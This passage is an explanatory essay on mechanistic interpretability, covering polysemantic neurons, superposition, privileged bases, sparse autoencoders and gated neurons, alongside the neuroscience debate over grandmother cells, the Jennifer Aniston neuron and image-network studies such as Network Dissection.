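# Features, polysemantic neurons and the search for a privileged basis

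## Neurons, directions and bases in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network computes its answers, much as an engineer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. To do that, they need parts to describe, and the obvious candidate is the neuron, a single unit of the network. They call a neuron monosemantic when it responds to only one recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image or the name of a city, and polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated. Many neurons are polysemantic, so researchers can't assume that each one stands for a single thing.

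For some years the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which features overlap so that a network can represent more of them than it could keep separate. Definitions of "feature" vary, but the word loosely means a property of the input that the network represents. If superposition is the right explanation, neurons are the wrong parts to study, and researchers have to train a second network to extract better ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its evidence and that most neurons are readable after all. In November, experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) pointed the same way. This dispute builds on the older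 question of whether a network's own coordinates mean anything or are just one arbitrary way of writing the numbers down. Researchers call coordinates a privileged basis if the architecture or the training process treats them differently from other directions.

### Vectors, directions and changes of basis

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, with one number for each unit. This list can be treated as an activation vector, so the activations of a layer with 3,000 units are a point in a 3,000-dimensional space. For a layer with two units, the activation vector *h* = (*h*₁, *h*₂) is a point on a plane. The first unit's activation is the point's horizontal coordinate, and the second unit's is its vertical coordinate.

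So a neuron is one axis of the space. The plane has plenty of other directions, though. A direction is an arrow of length 1, *u* = (*u*₁, *u*₂), and the amount of *h* that lies along it is the dot product:

> *u* · *h* = *u*₁*h*₁ + *u*₂*h*₂

For the direction (1, 0) this is simply the first neuron's activation. For the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) it is an equal blend of both neurons. As far as the geometry goes, a feature could sit on a diagonal just as well as on an axis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction *W*ᵢ and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

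> *h* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

One example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems use for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The features may depend on the input in complicated ways, since only the last step, from features to activations, has to be linear.

A basis is a minimal set of axes that can locate every point in a space. Changing the basis means describing the same points with different axes, and a network can often undergo such a change without any effect on what it computes. Suppose the next layer needs 3*h*₁ + *h*₂. If we replace the two activations with their sum, *s* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, and their difference, *t* = *h*₁ − *h*₂, the next layer can compute 2*s* + *t* and get the same result. In general, one can multiply the activations by any invertible matrix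 *M* and the following weights by its inverse *M*⁻¹, and the two cancel. Elhage and colleagues point out that this gives an identical model with completely different axes, so for something like a word embedding there is no reason to inspect the original axes in particular. The substitution generally fails once a layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which gives us a reason to inspect a neuron's axis that we lack for an arbitrary axis. However, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) notes that a privileged axis need not be monosemantic.

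### Where the neurons are in a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector *x*. This vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every later layer adds to. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

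The stream runs through a stack of blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, both of which read from the stream and add their results back to it. The attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its heads reads the stream at some positions and writes to it at another, so the position of "Curie" can receive information from that of "Marie". The MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger number of hidden units, applies a nonlinearity to each, and projects the result back to the vector's original size. Those hidden units are the model's neurons. After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

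An ordinary MLP neuron has an input vector *r* and an output vector *w*, each as long as the residual stream is wide. Ignoring constant offsets, its activation is

> *a* = *f*(*r* · *x*)

and it adds *a* times *w* to the stream. The function *f* is the nonlinearity. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). A smoother relative is Swish(*z*) = *z*/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which dips slightly below zero (to about −0.28) before it levels off. The output of the whole layer is the sum of *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ over all its neurons. However complicated the conditions under which a neuron fires, it can only ever push the stream back and forth along one fixed line, a fact on which Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, build their method of reading neurons by what they write.

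Most recent open models use a different neuron, which goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. The gated, or SwiGLU, neuron has a third weight vector, the gate *g*:

> *a* = Swish(*g* · *x*) × (*r* · *x*)

Shazeer compared gated SwiGLU neurons with ReLU neurons in a model with a 768-dimensional stream. The SwiGLU version had 2,048 neurons per layer instead of 3,072, so that its extra weights would not give it an advantage. Its prediction error on held-out text (log-perplexity) was 1.636, compared with 1.677 for the ReLU version. Shazeer offered no explanation, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". SwiGLU has since become standard. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

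The important change for interpreting neurons is in the signs of their activations. A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive, but a gated neuron multiplies two numbers that can each be positive or negative, so there are four cases. With a gate value of 2 and a linear input of 3 or −3, the activation is about 5.3 or −5.3. With a gate value of −2, the gate is nearly shut, and the same two inputs give about −0.7 and 0.7. A positive activation can therefore come from two positive numbers or two negative ones.

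In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B. Its output vector raises the score of the word "again", while its gate and input vectors both point roughly the opposite way. When the residual stream already points towards "again", its dot products with the gate and input vectors are both negative, so their product is positive and the neuron adds more "again". This double-negative case occurred on 17% of tokens, and its strongest examples were easy to interpret (the token "once", as in "once again"). On 68% of tokens the gate was positive and the linear input negative, which makes the activation negative, and the next word was usually another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Some recent work counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate units, called poles. That helps here, but the positive pole still covers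 both the double-negative case and a double-positive one in which Gerstner and Schütze saw no obvious pattern.

### Two neurons, two features, then three

A layer with two gated neurons might represent two features, "this is legal text" and "this is a recipe". The legal feature could lie along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) and the recipe feature along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71).

A legal document gives the activations (0.71, 0.71) and a recipe gives (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron fires equally for both. The second goes positive for legal text and negative for recipes. Both neurons respond to both features, so someone who inspected them one at a time would call them polysemantic. (Counting poles separately would rescue the second neuron, but not the first.)

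Two dimensions are still enough for the two features. The two diagonals are at right angles, so the dot product with each recovers its own feature exactly, whatever the strength of the other. For example, a document with legal strength 1 and recipe strength 0.5 has the activations (1.06, 0.35). Its dot product with the legal direction is 1, and with the recipe direction 0.5. The only problem is that the neurons' axes don't line up with the features' directions. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns each one with a single feature.

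Now add a third feature, "this is a weather report". A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so the features have to share. The fairest arrangement spaces them 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Weather report | −0.5 | −0.87 |

This is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another. When a document is purely legal, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the recipe and weather report features each get a false reading. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero and leaves 1, 0, 0, which is correct. If a document is both legal and a recipe, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the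 ReLU leaves each true feature at half its proper strength. If all three features are present, their vectors sum to zero, so the activations are the same as for a document with none of them.

The scheme therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together. Suppose each is present in 1% of documents, independently of the others. Then about 1% of the documents that have any of the three features have more than one, so errors are rare. If each were present in half of all documents, 57% of the documents with any of the features would have more than one, and the network would perform better if it dropped one feature and represented the other two without interference. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small networks to compress artificial features through a narrow layer and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were usually active, the networks kept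 only as many as they had dimensions. As the features became sparser, the networks stored extra ones at an angle to each other. Some networks formed exactly this triangle, in which each feature has, by the paper's measure, 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds, of a dimension, where the quarters are its squared overlaps with the other two. Spaces with many dimensions have room for far more features than a plane does, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

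No rotation can fix the three-feature case, because two axes cannot carry three features separately, so at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature. Superposition among neurons therefore implies polysemantic neurons, but the first arrangement, with its two diagonals, shows that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes polysemanticity as something people observe and superposition as a hypothesis about its cause. The essay suggests that superposition probably causes a good share of the polysemanticity in real networks, but criticizes researchers and funders for often treating the two words as synonyms. This confusion matters in practice because a method that finds the right rotation would completely solve the two-feature problem but be of little use for the three-feature one.

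It also matters where superposition is thought to occur. A typical MLP layer has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that, halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have therefore already written to the stream for each of its dimensions. This makes the pressure to overlap greater in the stream than among the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but none in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, accept superposition in both places but separate the difficulties it causes. They argue that even with a perfect list of features, the connections between those features would still have to pass through the narrow stream and would pick up spurious links there.

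### Sparse autoencoders, and why the choice of unit matters

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first to undo superposition. It has a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has neurons (for example, 4,000 for a layer of 512). For each activation vector, it selects a few directions and gives them positive strengths so that their weighted sum is close to the original. Each learned unit, with its direction, is called a latent. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many latents at once. Without that penalty, the problem would have no definite answer. In the triangle above, the three directions sum to zero, so the activations (1, 0) could mean "legal text, strength 1" or "legal text, strength 3, plus a recipe and a weather report of strength 2 each". The penalty selects the first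 reading. Training does not establish whether the network also uses the simplest reading.

Anyone trying to explain a model is partly choosing between studying the model itself and studying an approximation of it. Tigges and colleagues give this as a main reason to prefer neurons, which are already in the model and are what it computes with. If superposition is common, however, an explanation in terms of neurons will be faithful to the model but nearly unreadable.

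The same choice is more urgent in monitoring, where an alarm must be set on particular neurons or directions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to inspecting activations directly, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In the two-feature example, an alarm on the first neuron would go off for recipes as readily as for legal text, while an alarm on the right diagonal would make no mistakes. The gap appears smaller in real models. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons selected without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

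Choosing the wrong unit does the most visible damage when editing a network. Suppose an engineer wants the two-neuron layer to stop representing legal text, and sets the first neuron to zero. A legal document now gives (0, 0.71) instead of (0.71, 0.71). Its legal reading falls only to 0.5, and its recipe reading changes from 0 to −0.5. Recipes are distorted in the same way. Removing the legal direction instead would remove the whole feature and leave recipes unchanged. Facts in language models seem to be spread over neurons in a similar way, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. However, those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, which would be unexpected if the network had assigned its features to neurons arbitrarily.

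## One cell or many: the debate in neuroscience and connectionism

Scientists debated whether to study single units or patterns of activity in brains before they took up the question in artificial networks. In 1972 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception as five dogmas, which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. Barlow held that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible. He also held that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of the brain's high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. He took faster firing in such a neuron to indicate greater certainty that its trigger feature is present.

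The extreme version of this idea is the grandmother cell, a neuron that responds only to a person's grandmother. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the name to a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In the tale, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, and destroys them all in Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy still remembers the blintzes but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Lettvin did not know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same thing in 1967, in the form of what he called "gnostic" units. Barlow thought that a single cell could not capture all the dimensions of a percept and preferred a small group of "cardinal" cells.

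From 1969, Gross and colleagues reported neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively to hands or faces. For some time these were the best evidence for grandmother cells, but they didn't quite fit the description because even the most selective face cells usually fired for several faces, though more weakly for some. The cells also varied in which aspects of a face they responded to. Gross concluded that a specialised group of such cells probably represents a particular grandmother.

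### Distributed representations and coarse coding

Connectionists model the mind with networks of simple, neuron-like units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local (later writers often say localist) if it uses one unit for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps to represent many entities. Both conditions are necessary, since a thousand identical cells that stood only for one grandmother would meet the first but still be a local code.

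This definition allows the units to be intelligible. Plaut and McClelland (2010) note in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that Paul Smolensky, another leading connectionist, considered it irrelevant to the theory whether anyone could interpret them.

Distributed codes have the advantage of generalising automatically. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the connections from all the units in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. In a local code, the gorilla unit's connections would stay the same unless the designer added another mechanism.

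Distributed codes can also be more accurate. Suppose 100 on-off units have to record the position of a dot in a square. If each unit stands for one cell of a 10-by-10 grid, the units distinguish only 10 positions along each side. If 50 units stand for columns and 50 for rows, they distinguish 50. But the second arrangement is ambiguous when there are two dots. Dots at column 3, row 7 and column 20, row 40 turn on the same four units as dots at column 3, row 40 and column 20, row 7. The active units don't specify which column goes with which row, which Hinton and colleagues call the binding problem.

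In coarse coding, each unit responds to a dot anywhere inside a large circle, and the circles overlap at random. As a dot moves across the square, the set of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle. If there are *n* circles of radius *r*, a line across the square passes through about 2*nr* of them. It crosses two edges in each, so the number of positions the units can distinguish along the line is roughly

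> 4*nr*

A hundred circles of radius 0.1 distinguish about 40 positions. Doubling the radius makes each unit less precise but raises the number of distinguishable positions to 80.

| Use of the 100 units | Units active for one dot | Positions along a line | Two dots at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per grid cell | 1 | 10 | Clear, unless both are in one cell |
| 50 columns, 50 rows | 2 | 50 | Ambiguous |
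| Circles of radius 0.1 | About 3 | About 40 | Clear if more than 0.2 apart |
| Circles of radius 0.2 | About 13 | About 80 | Clear if more than 0.4 apart |

In a space with *k* dimensions, accuracy is proportional to *nr*ᵏ⁻¹. Hinton and colleagues give the example of the end of an edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six dimensions to describe. Doubling the radius in this case improves accuracy by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. With one unit per zone, a million units would distinguish only 10 values in each dimension.

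Coarse coding can be ambiguous when there is more than one dot. If two dots are further apart than the diameter of a unit's circle, no unit responds to both, and the active units fall into two separate groups. If they are closer, or if many dots crowd together, different arrangements can activate the same units. Coarse coding therefore needs sparse features, just as superposition does in artificial networks. It also suits only tasks in which neighbouring dots should have similar effects, because such dots activate mostly the same units.

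### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded neurons in eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus. In a first session, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response.

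They recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and the rest were groups that the electrodes could not separate. Only 132 units responded to any picture, meaning they fired at least five standard deviations above their baseline. On average, each of these responded to 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one of them responded consistently to different views of a particular person, building, animal or object.

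In one patient, a neuron in the hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and barely or not at all for the other 80 pictures the patient saw. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. A group of neurons responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The two buildings look fairly different, but the patient had taken both for the Opera House. The activity seems to have depended on what the patient thought the picture showed, since the shapes in the pictures can't easily explain it.

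Quian Quiroga and colleagues nevertheless denied that they had found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 consistent units responded to two different people or things, and the researchers had time to test only a tiny share of what the patients could recognise. A more persuasive reason is that if a cell responded to only one thing in 10,000, 90 random pictures would have less than a 1% chance of including it, yet 13% of the units responded to something. (The researchers did choose some pictures after interviewing the patients, which must have improved the odds.) Finding the Aniston cell so easily suggests that it had other triggers, and *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

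In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used this reasoning to estimate sparseness, *a*, the fraction of all stimuli to which a neuron responds. If the brain stores *U* things, a grandmother cell has *a* = 1/*U*, while in a fully distributed code *a* is about ½. Using Bayes' rule and data on 1,425 units from 11 patients, they concluded that *a* probably lies between 0.2% and 1%, with a best estimate of 0.54%. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so each cell would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. The region has about a billion neurons, so each object would activate some five million. This code is sparse because each object activates only a small fraction of the neurons, but the neurons are not grandmother cells, because each responds to many objects. Members of the same group later used this conclusion as the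 title of a paper, *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008).

The figure of 50 to 150 is rough. Electrodes mostly miss neurons that stay silent, so Waydo and colleagues regarded their estimate of *a* as an upper bound. They also assumed all neurons were equally sparse. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, dropped this assumption and concluded that the vast majority of neurons are almost silent, in which case an average is a poor description of a typical cell.

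### Bowers against Plaut and McClelland

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that findings like these are compatible with localist theories, because a grandmother cell can respond to more than one thing. On his account, the cell responds most strongly to one familiar person, word or object and less strongly to similar ones. The brain identifies that person, word or object when the cell's firing passes a threshold. In a well-known model of reading, for example, the unit for the word "blur" becomes partly active when the input is "blue", but it still codes only for "blur".

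Plaut and McClelland replied that the recordings could not establish the theory either. In one experiment, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to just one of 27 faces. It might have responded just as strongly to a 28th, or it might have been responding to a detail that only one of the 27 had. Bowers had suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli for each cell might all show the same person. But then each cell would respond to only one of the things the brain stores, and if that one thing were at least 0.2% of the total, the brain could store no more than 500 things.

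They also thought Bowers had confused how many neurons respond to a thing with how closely related the things that trigger a single neuron are. A code can be very sparse even if each of its neurons responds to several unrelated things. In the rat hippocampus, for example, the same neuron can mark entirely different places in two similar environments.

Their main objection was that nobody can say what counts as "one thing". Their example was a piece of toast that Bowers might have had for breakfast on February 28, 2009. Bowers had never seen that piece before, so recognising it could not depend on a cell dedicated to it. A single cell for all toast would lose differences that sometimes matter, such as the type of bread. If every remembered piece had its own cell, recognising a new piece would draw on many of these cells, and the code would no longer be localist.

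Bowers replied in 2010 that grandmother cell theory had only ever been about familiar categories, and he quotes that reply in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. On this view, McClelland needs a cell for one particular tulip in a vase only if he can tell it from the other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell is enough, and neurons active at lower levels of the visual system may account for how each tulip looks.

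This addresses the worry that there are too few neurons for every tulip to have its own. It also concedes much of the localist position, because the differences between tulips now depend on a pattern over many cells. Bowers draws the line at what a person can identify, but that line is not sharp, since most people can identify burnt toast, rye toast and heavily buttered toast as well as toast in general.

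### Why a network might learn selective units

Bowers had a positive argument too, based on what the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg called the superposition catastrophe. Suppose four units represent four animals by these patterns:

> cat 1100  dog 0011  cow 1010  pig 0101

Each pattern is clear by itself. But a cat and a dog together give 1111, and so do a cow and a pig. The units can represent any one animal but not every pair. With a separate unit for each animal there would be no such confusion. ("Superposition" here means adding together the patterns of things that are present at the same time, rather than storing more features than there are dimensions.)

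Short-term memory has to hold several things at once, so it might favour selective units. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues first tested this idea in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), then ran a more informative experiment in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015). The second experiment used an artificial language of 1,000 three-letter words (a few of the "letters" were pairs, such as "ea"). They trained a network with 200 hidden units to repeat either single words or lists of up to nine, drawn from a vocabulary of 30 or 300 words, and then tested it on words outside that vocabulary.

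With single words, the network could repeat 81% of new words after training on the small vocabulary and all of them after training on the large one. None of its hidden units was selective for a letter. With lists from the small vocabulary, it recalled familiar words but failed almost completely on new ones. Bowers and colleagues think it resolved ambiguous blends in favour of words it had already seen. This could not work with lists from the large vocabulary, because too many familiar words could have produced the same blend. Selective units appeared only with these lists, and recall of new words was excellent.

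Hidden unit 18, for instance, was active only for words containing "k". The researchers scored a unit's selectivity by the smallest gap in activation between any word with the letter and any word without it. Thirty-three units scored above 0.1, and together they covered 23 of the 30 letters. When the researchers removed selective units one at a time, the network failed, on average, on about 25% of the words that contained the unit's letter and on almost none of the others. Removing one of the units for "i" made it fail on every word with an "i", while removing some other units had no effect, in several cases perhaps because another unit coded for the same letter.

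This is good evidence against the common view that networks need distributed codes in order to generalise. It is weaker evidence for grandmother cells, because most of the 200 hidden units were not selective, and those that were stood for letters. As Plaut and McClelland had pointed out about the older reading model, a code that is local for letters is distributed for words, since each word activates several letter units and each letter unit serves many words. They had also expected the demands of a task to determine how selective a network's units become. Other pressures could also make units more selective, such as the energy that firing uses and the constraint that firing rates cannot be negative. Selective units also appear in networks trained on images.

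### Mixed selectivity

Some tasks favour the opposite arrangement. Suppose a monkey must press a button for a face in task A, but for anything other than a face in task B. One neuron, *p*, is active (1) in task A and silent (0) in task B. Another, *q*, is active for faces. Both are perfectly selective. A third neuron, which adds up its inputs with weights *u* and *v* and fires if the total exceeds a threshold *θ*, should trigger the press. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

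> *u* + *v* > *θ*  and  0 > *θ*  (press)
>
> *u* ≤ *θ*  and  *v* ≤ *θ*  (do not press)

Adding the first pair gives *u* + *v* > 2*θ*, and adding the second pair gives *u* + *v* ≤ 2*θ*, so no weights will work. A third neuron that is active only for faces in task A, with activity *pq*, makes the task solvable. The sum 1 − *p* − *q* + 2*pq* is 1 in both cases where the monkey should press and 0 in both cases where it shouldn't. There are 16 ways to sort the four situations into "press" and "do not press". The two selective neurons allow 14 of them, and the third neuron makes all 16 possible.

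A neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity if its response depends on a combination of factors and not just on the sum of their separate effects. Hinton and colleagues had already described this dependence on combinations for pairs of coordinates. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) found many such neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. A linear readout of the recorded activity could make more distinctions on correct trials than on incorrect ones. This fits the idea that the monkeys needed the mixed responses, though a lapse of attention might cause both the errors and the change in activity.

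In this example, the extra cell is useful because it mixes, so mixed neurons need not be a compromise forced on a brain with too few cells. It is also unclear whether the cell responds to more than "one thing", since "a face in task A" exactly describes its trigger. Someone who tested it only with faces and houses would miss the role of the task.

### What "represents" means

Later recordings have not ended the dispute. In 2017 Chang and Tsao reported that face cells in monkeys each respond to one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", and that about 200 of them together specify a face. They took this to rule out cells for individual faces. Bowers objected that the monkeys had been looking at unfamiliar humans, and that no version of the theory that single cells represent individuals predicts a dedicated cell for a stranger.

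In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) argue that human medial temporal neurons tend to carry little sensory detail, and that a full memory combines them with neurons elsewhere in the cortex that carry that detail. This is close to Bowers's account of the tulip. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, a newer analysis of 721 neurons from 24 people, suggests that patterns of activity across many neurons encode visual categories. The preprint version reports that, for each of five picture categories, on average only 19% to 28% of the neurons contributed nothing to a statistical decoder. This differs less from the Aniston results than it seems to, because contributing to a decoder is a much weaker requirement than a burst of firing five standard deviations above baseline.

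Part of the disagreement is over the word "represents". For Plaut and McClelland, a representation is a pattern of activity, so a neuron helps to represent everything that activates it. Bowers asks what a neuron "codes for", which Plaut and McClelland interpret as a question about where the network's knowledge is stored. In the reading model, the word "time" activates many units, but the knowledge that it is a word depends on one, and without that unit the model no longer recognizes it as a word. A neuron could therefore respond to a hundred things and code for only one of them, and we could not tell which from recordings of its activity alone.

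Testing whether grandmother cells play a causal role would require removing neurons and seeing what is lost. *Grandmother cells* (2016) reports no known case of a patient who lost the ability to recognise one highly familiar object and nothing else, and treats this as evidence that such cells play no causal role. But supporters of grandmother cells have always assumed that there are many copies of each, and the surgeon in Lettvin's story had to destroy 18,000. If millions of neurons respond to each familiar person and are scattered among all the others, a stroke or operation is unlikely to remove them all and spare the rest.

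## Neurons in image networks, and the cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

Researchers can record how any unit in an artificial network responds to a million images and then delete that unit, whereas no surgeon could find every copy of a grandmother cell. Much of the early work was on image networks. In 2012, a team at Google trained one on about 10 million unlabeled images from YouTube, and one of its units became famous as the "cat neuron". Other groups soon reported units that detected table lamps, bicycle wheels or people. They usually looked at the images that activated a unit most strongly, and it wasn't obvious how much this proved.

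### Random directions and Network Dissection

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether units were any better than other directions. They first found the images that most activated a unit. Then they picked a random direction *v* in the same layer and found the images *x* with the largest values of

> φ(*x*) · *v*

where φ(*x*) is the layer's activation vector. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round lower stroke. The top images for one random direction were nearly all 5s, and the caption gives it an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". With photographs and AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, both kinds of direction again produced sets of images that seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the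 space of activations as a whole, and that the network's own axes are no better than random ones for inspecting it.

Szegedy and colleagues' test was lenient. They judged the images by eye, and some of their descriptions of both units and random directions contained an "or", so a neuron for cat faces or car fronts would pass. Networks also tend to give similar images similar activation vectors, so the images that score highest along almost any direction will probably resemble one another. And, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged, a few top images reveal little about how a unit behaves on all the others.

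Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a score instead. They put together a set of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The networks they studied were convolutional, which means that each unit is applied at every position in the image and produces a map of where it is active. They enlarged each map to the size of the image and highlighted only the positions in the top 0.5% of the unit's activations over the whole data set. The score compares this highlighted region with the region that carries a given label:

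> IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one of them

Suppose a unit highlights 6,000 pixels, lamps cover 10,000, and 1,200 pixels are in both. Then 14,800 pixels are in at least one region, and the intersection over union (IoU) is 1,200/14,800, or about 0.08. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04, so this one would count as a lamp detector, even though 80% of what it highlights isn't a lamp. An overlap of about 620 pixels would have been enough. They report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

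They then tested the claim from 2013 directly by applying a random rotation to the activations of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognise places. The rest of the network can undo a rotation, like any other change of basis, so it does not reduce accuracy. However, the number of concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. If concepts lay in most directions, the rotation would not have reduced that number. With partial rotations, the number declined steadily as the angle grew.

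The two papers reach opposite conclusions about the axes, but their observations are compatible. Szegedy and colleagues checked whether the top images along a direction had something in common, and found that they did for nearly every direction. Bau and colleagues counted how many different labelled concepts the directions matched, using a much larger share of the images. A random direction can easily have similar-looking top images and still match no concept closely enough to score 0.04. The rotation test is much better evidence on whether the axes are special, because it has a fixed standard and a control.

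But it doesn't show that each unit has only one meaning. Bau and colleagues kept only the best-scoring label for each unit, so a unit for both cats and cars could count as a cat detector. The method also depends on its list of concepts. People described one unit as "horizontal lines", but the method labelled it "crosswalk". When paid raters checked the labels of units that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where the list had few suitable concepts. A unit that detected a shape nobody had labelled would get the name of some object with that shape, or no name.

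### Deleting selective neurons

A network might contain a neuron that detects cats and yet hardly depend on it. Ari Morcos and colleagues deleted neurons, singly and in groups, and measured how much performance fell (summarised in DeepMind, 2018). Neurons with an obvious meaning were no more important than confusing ones. Networks that did well on new images withstood deletions better than networks that could classify only images they had already seen. Vitalab's *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) explains that the researchers forced some networks to memorise by giving them wrong labels. The networks that relied more on single directions tended to generalise worse, so a highly selective neuron could even be a bad sign.

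Overall performance is an imprecise measure of what a neuron does, though. If a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes, removing a neuron that is essential to one class and irrelevant to the rest lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Removing a confusing neuron that helps slightly with many classes could easily lower it more. Tests of specific effects have given different results. *What One Neuron Knows* describes an experiment in which removing one unit associated with trees from an image-generating network reduced the number of trees by 53.3%. This is closer to the specific failures that Bowers and colleagues saw when they deleted letter units.

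The most striking selective neurons came from CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, compared them with the neurons Quian Quiroga's group had found in the human brain. One CLIP neuron responded to Lady Gaga and another to Spider-Man, and such a neuron could respond to a photograph, a drawing or the written name. But CLIP represented the vast majority of the people it recognised with combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each. It therefore seems to have used something like a local code for a few celebrities and a distributed code for everybody else.

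By then some researchers had responded to doubts about these findings by studying a few neurons in great depth. *Curve Detectors* does this for one family of neurons. It says that researchers might be able to reverse-engineer a whole network if every neuron were meaningful and the connections between them formed meaningful circuits, but it adds that some neurons are not meaningful.

### The two examples in "Zoom In"

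Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons in *Zoom In*. They studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. They were optimistic about most of what they found. The early layers had detectors for edges and curves, the later ones had detectors for wheels and floppy ears, and many neurons that seemed mysterious at first turned out to have a simple explanation. But they also warned against expecting this of every neuron, since networks often contain polysemantic ones.

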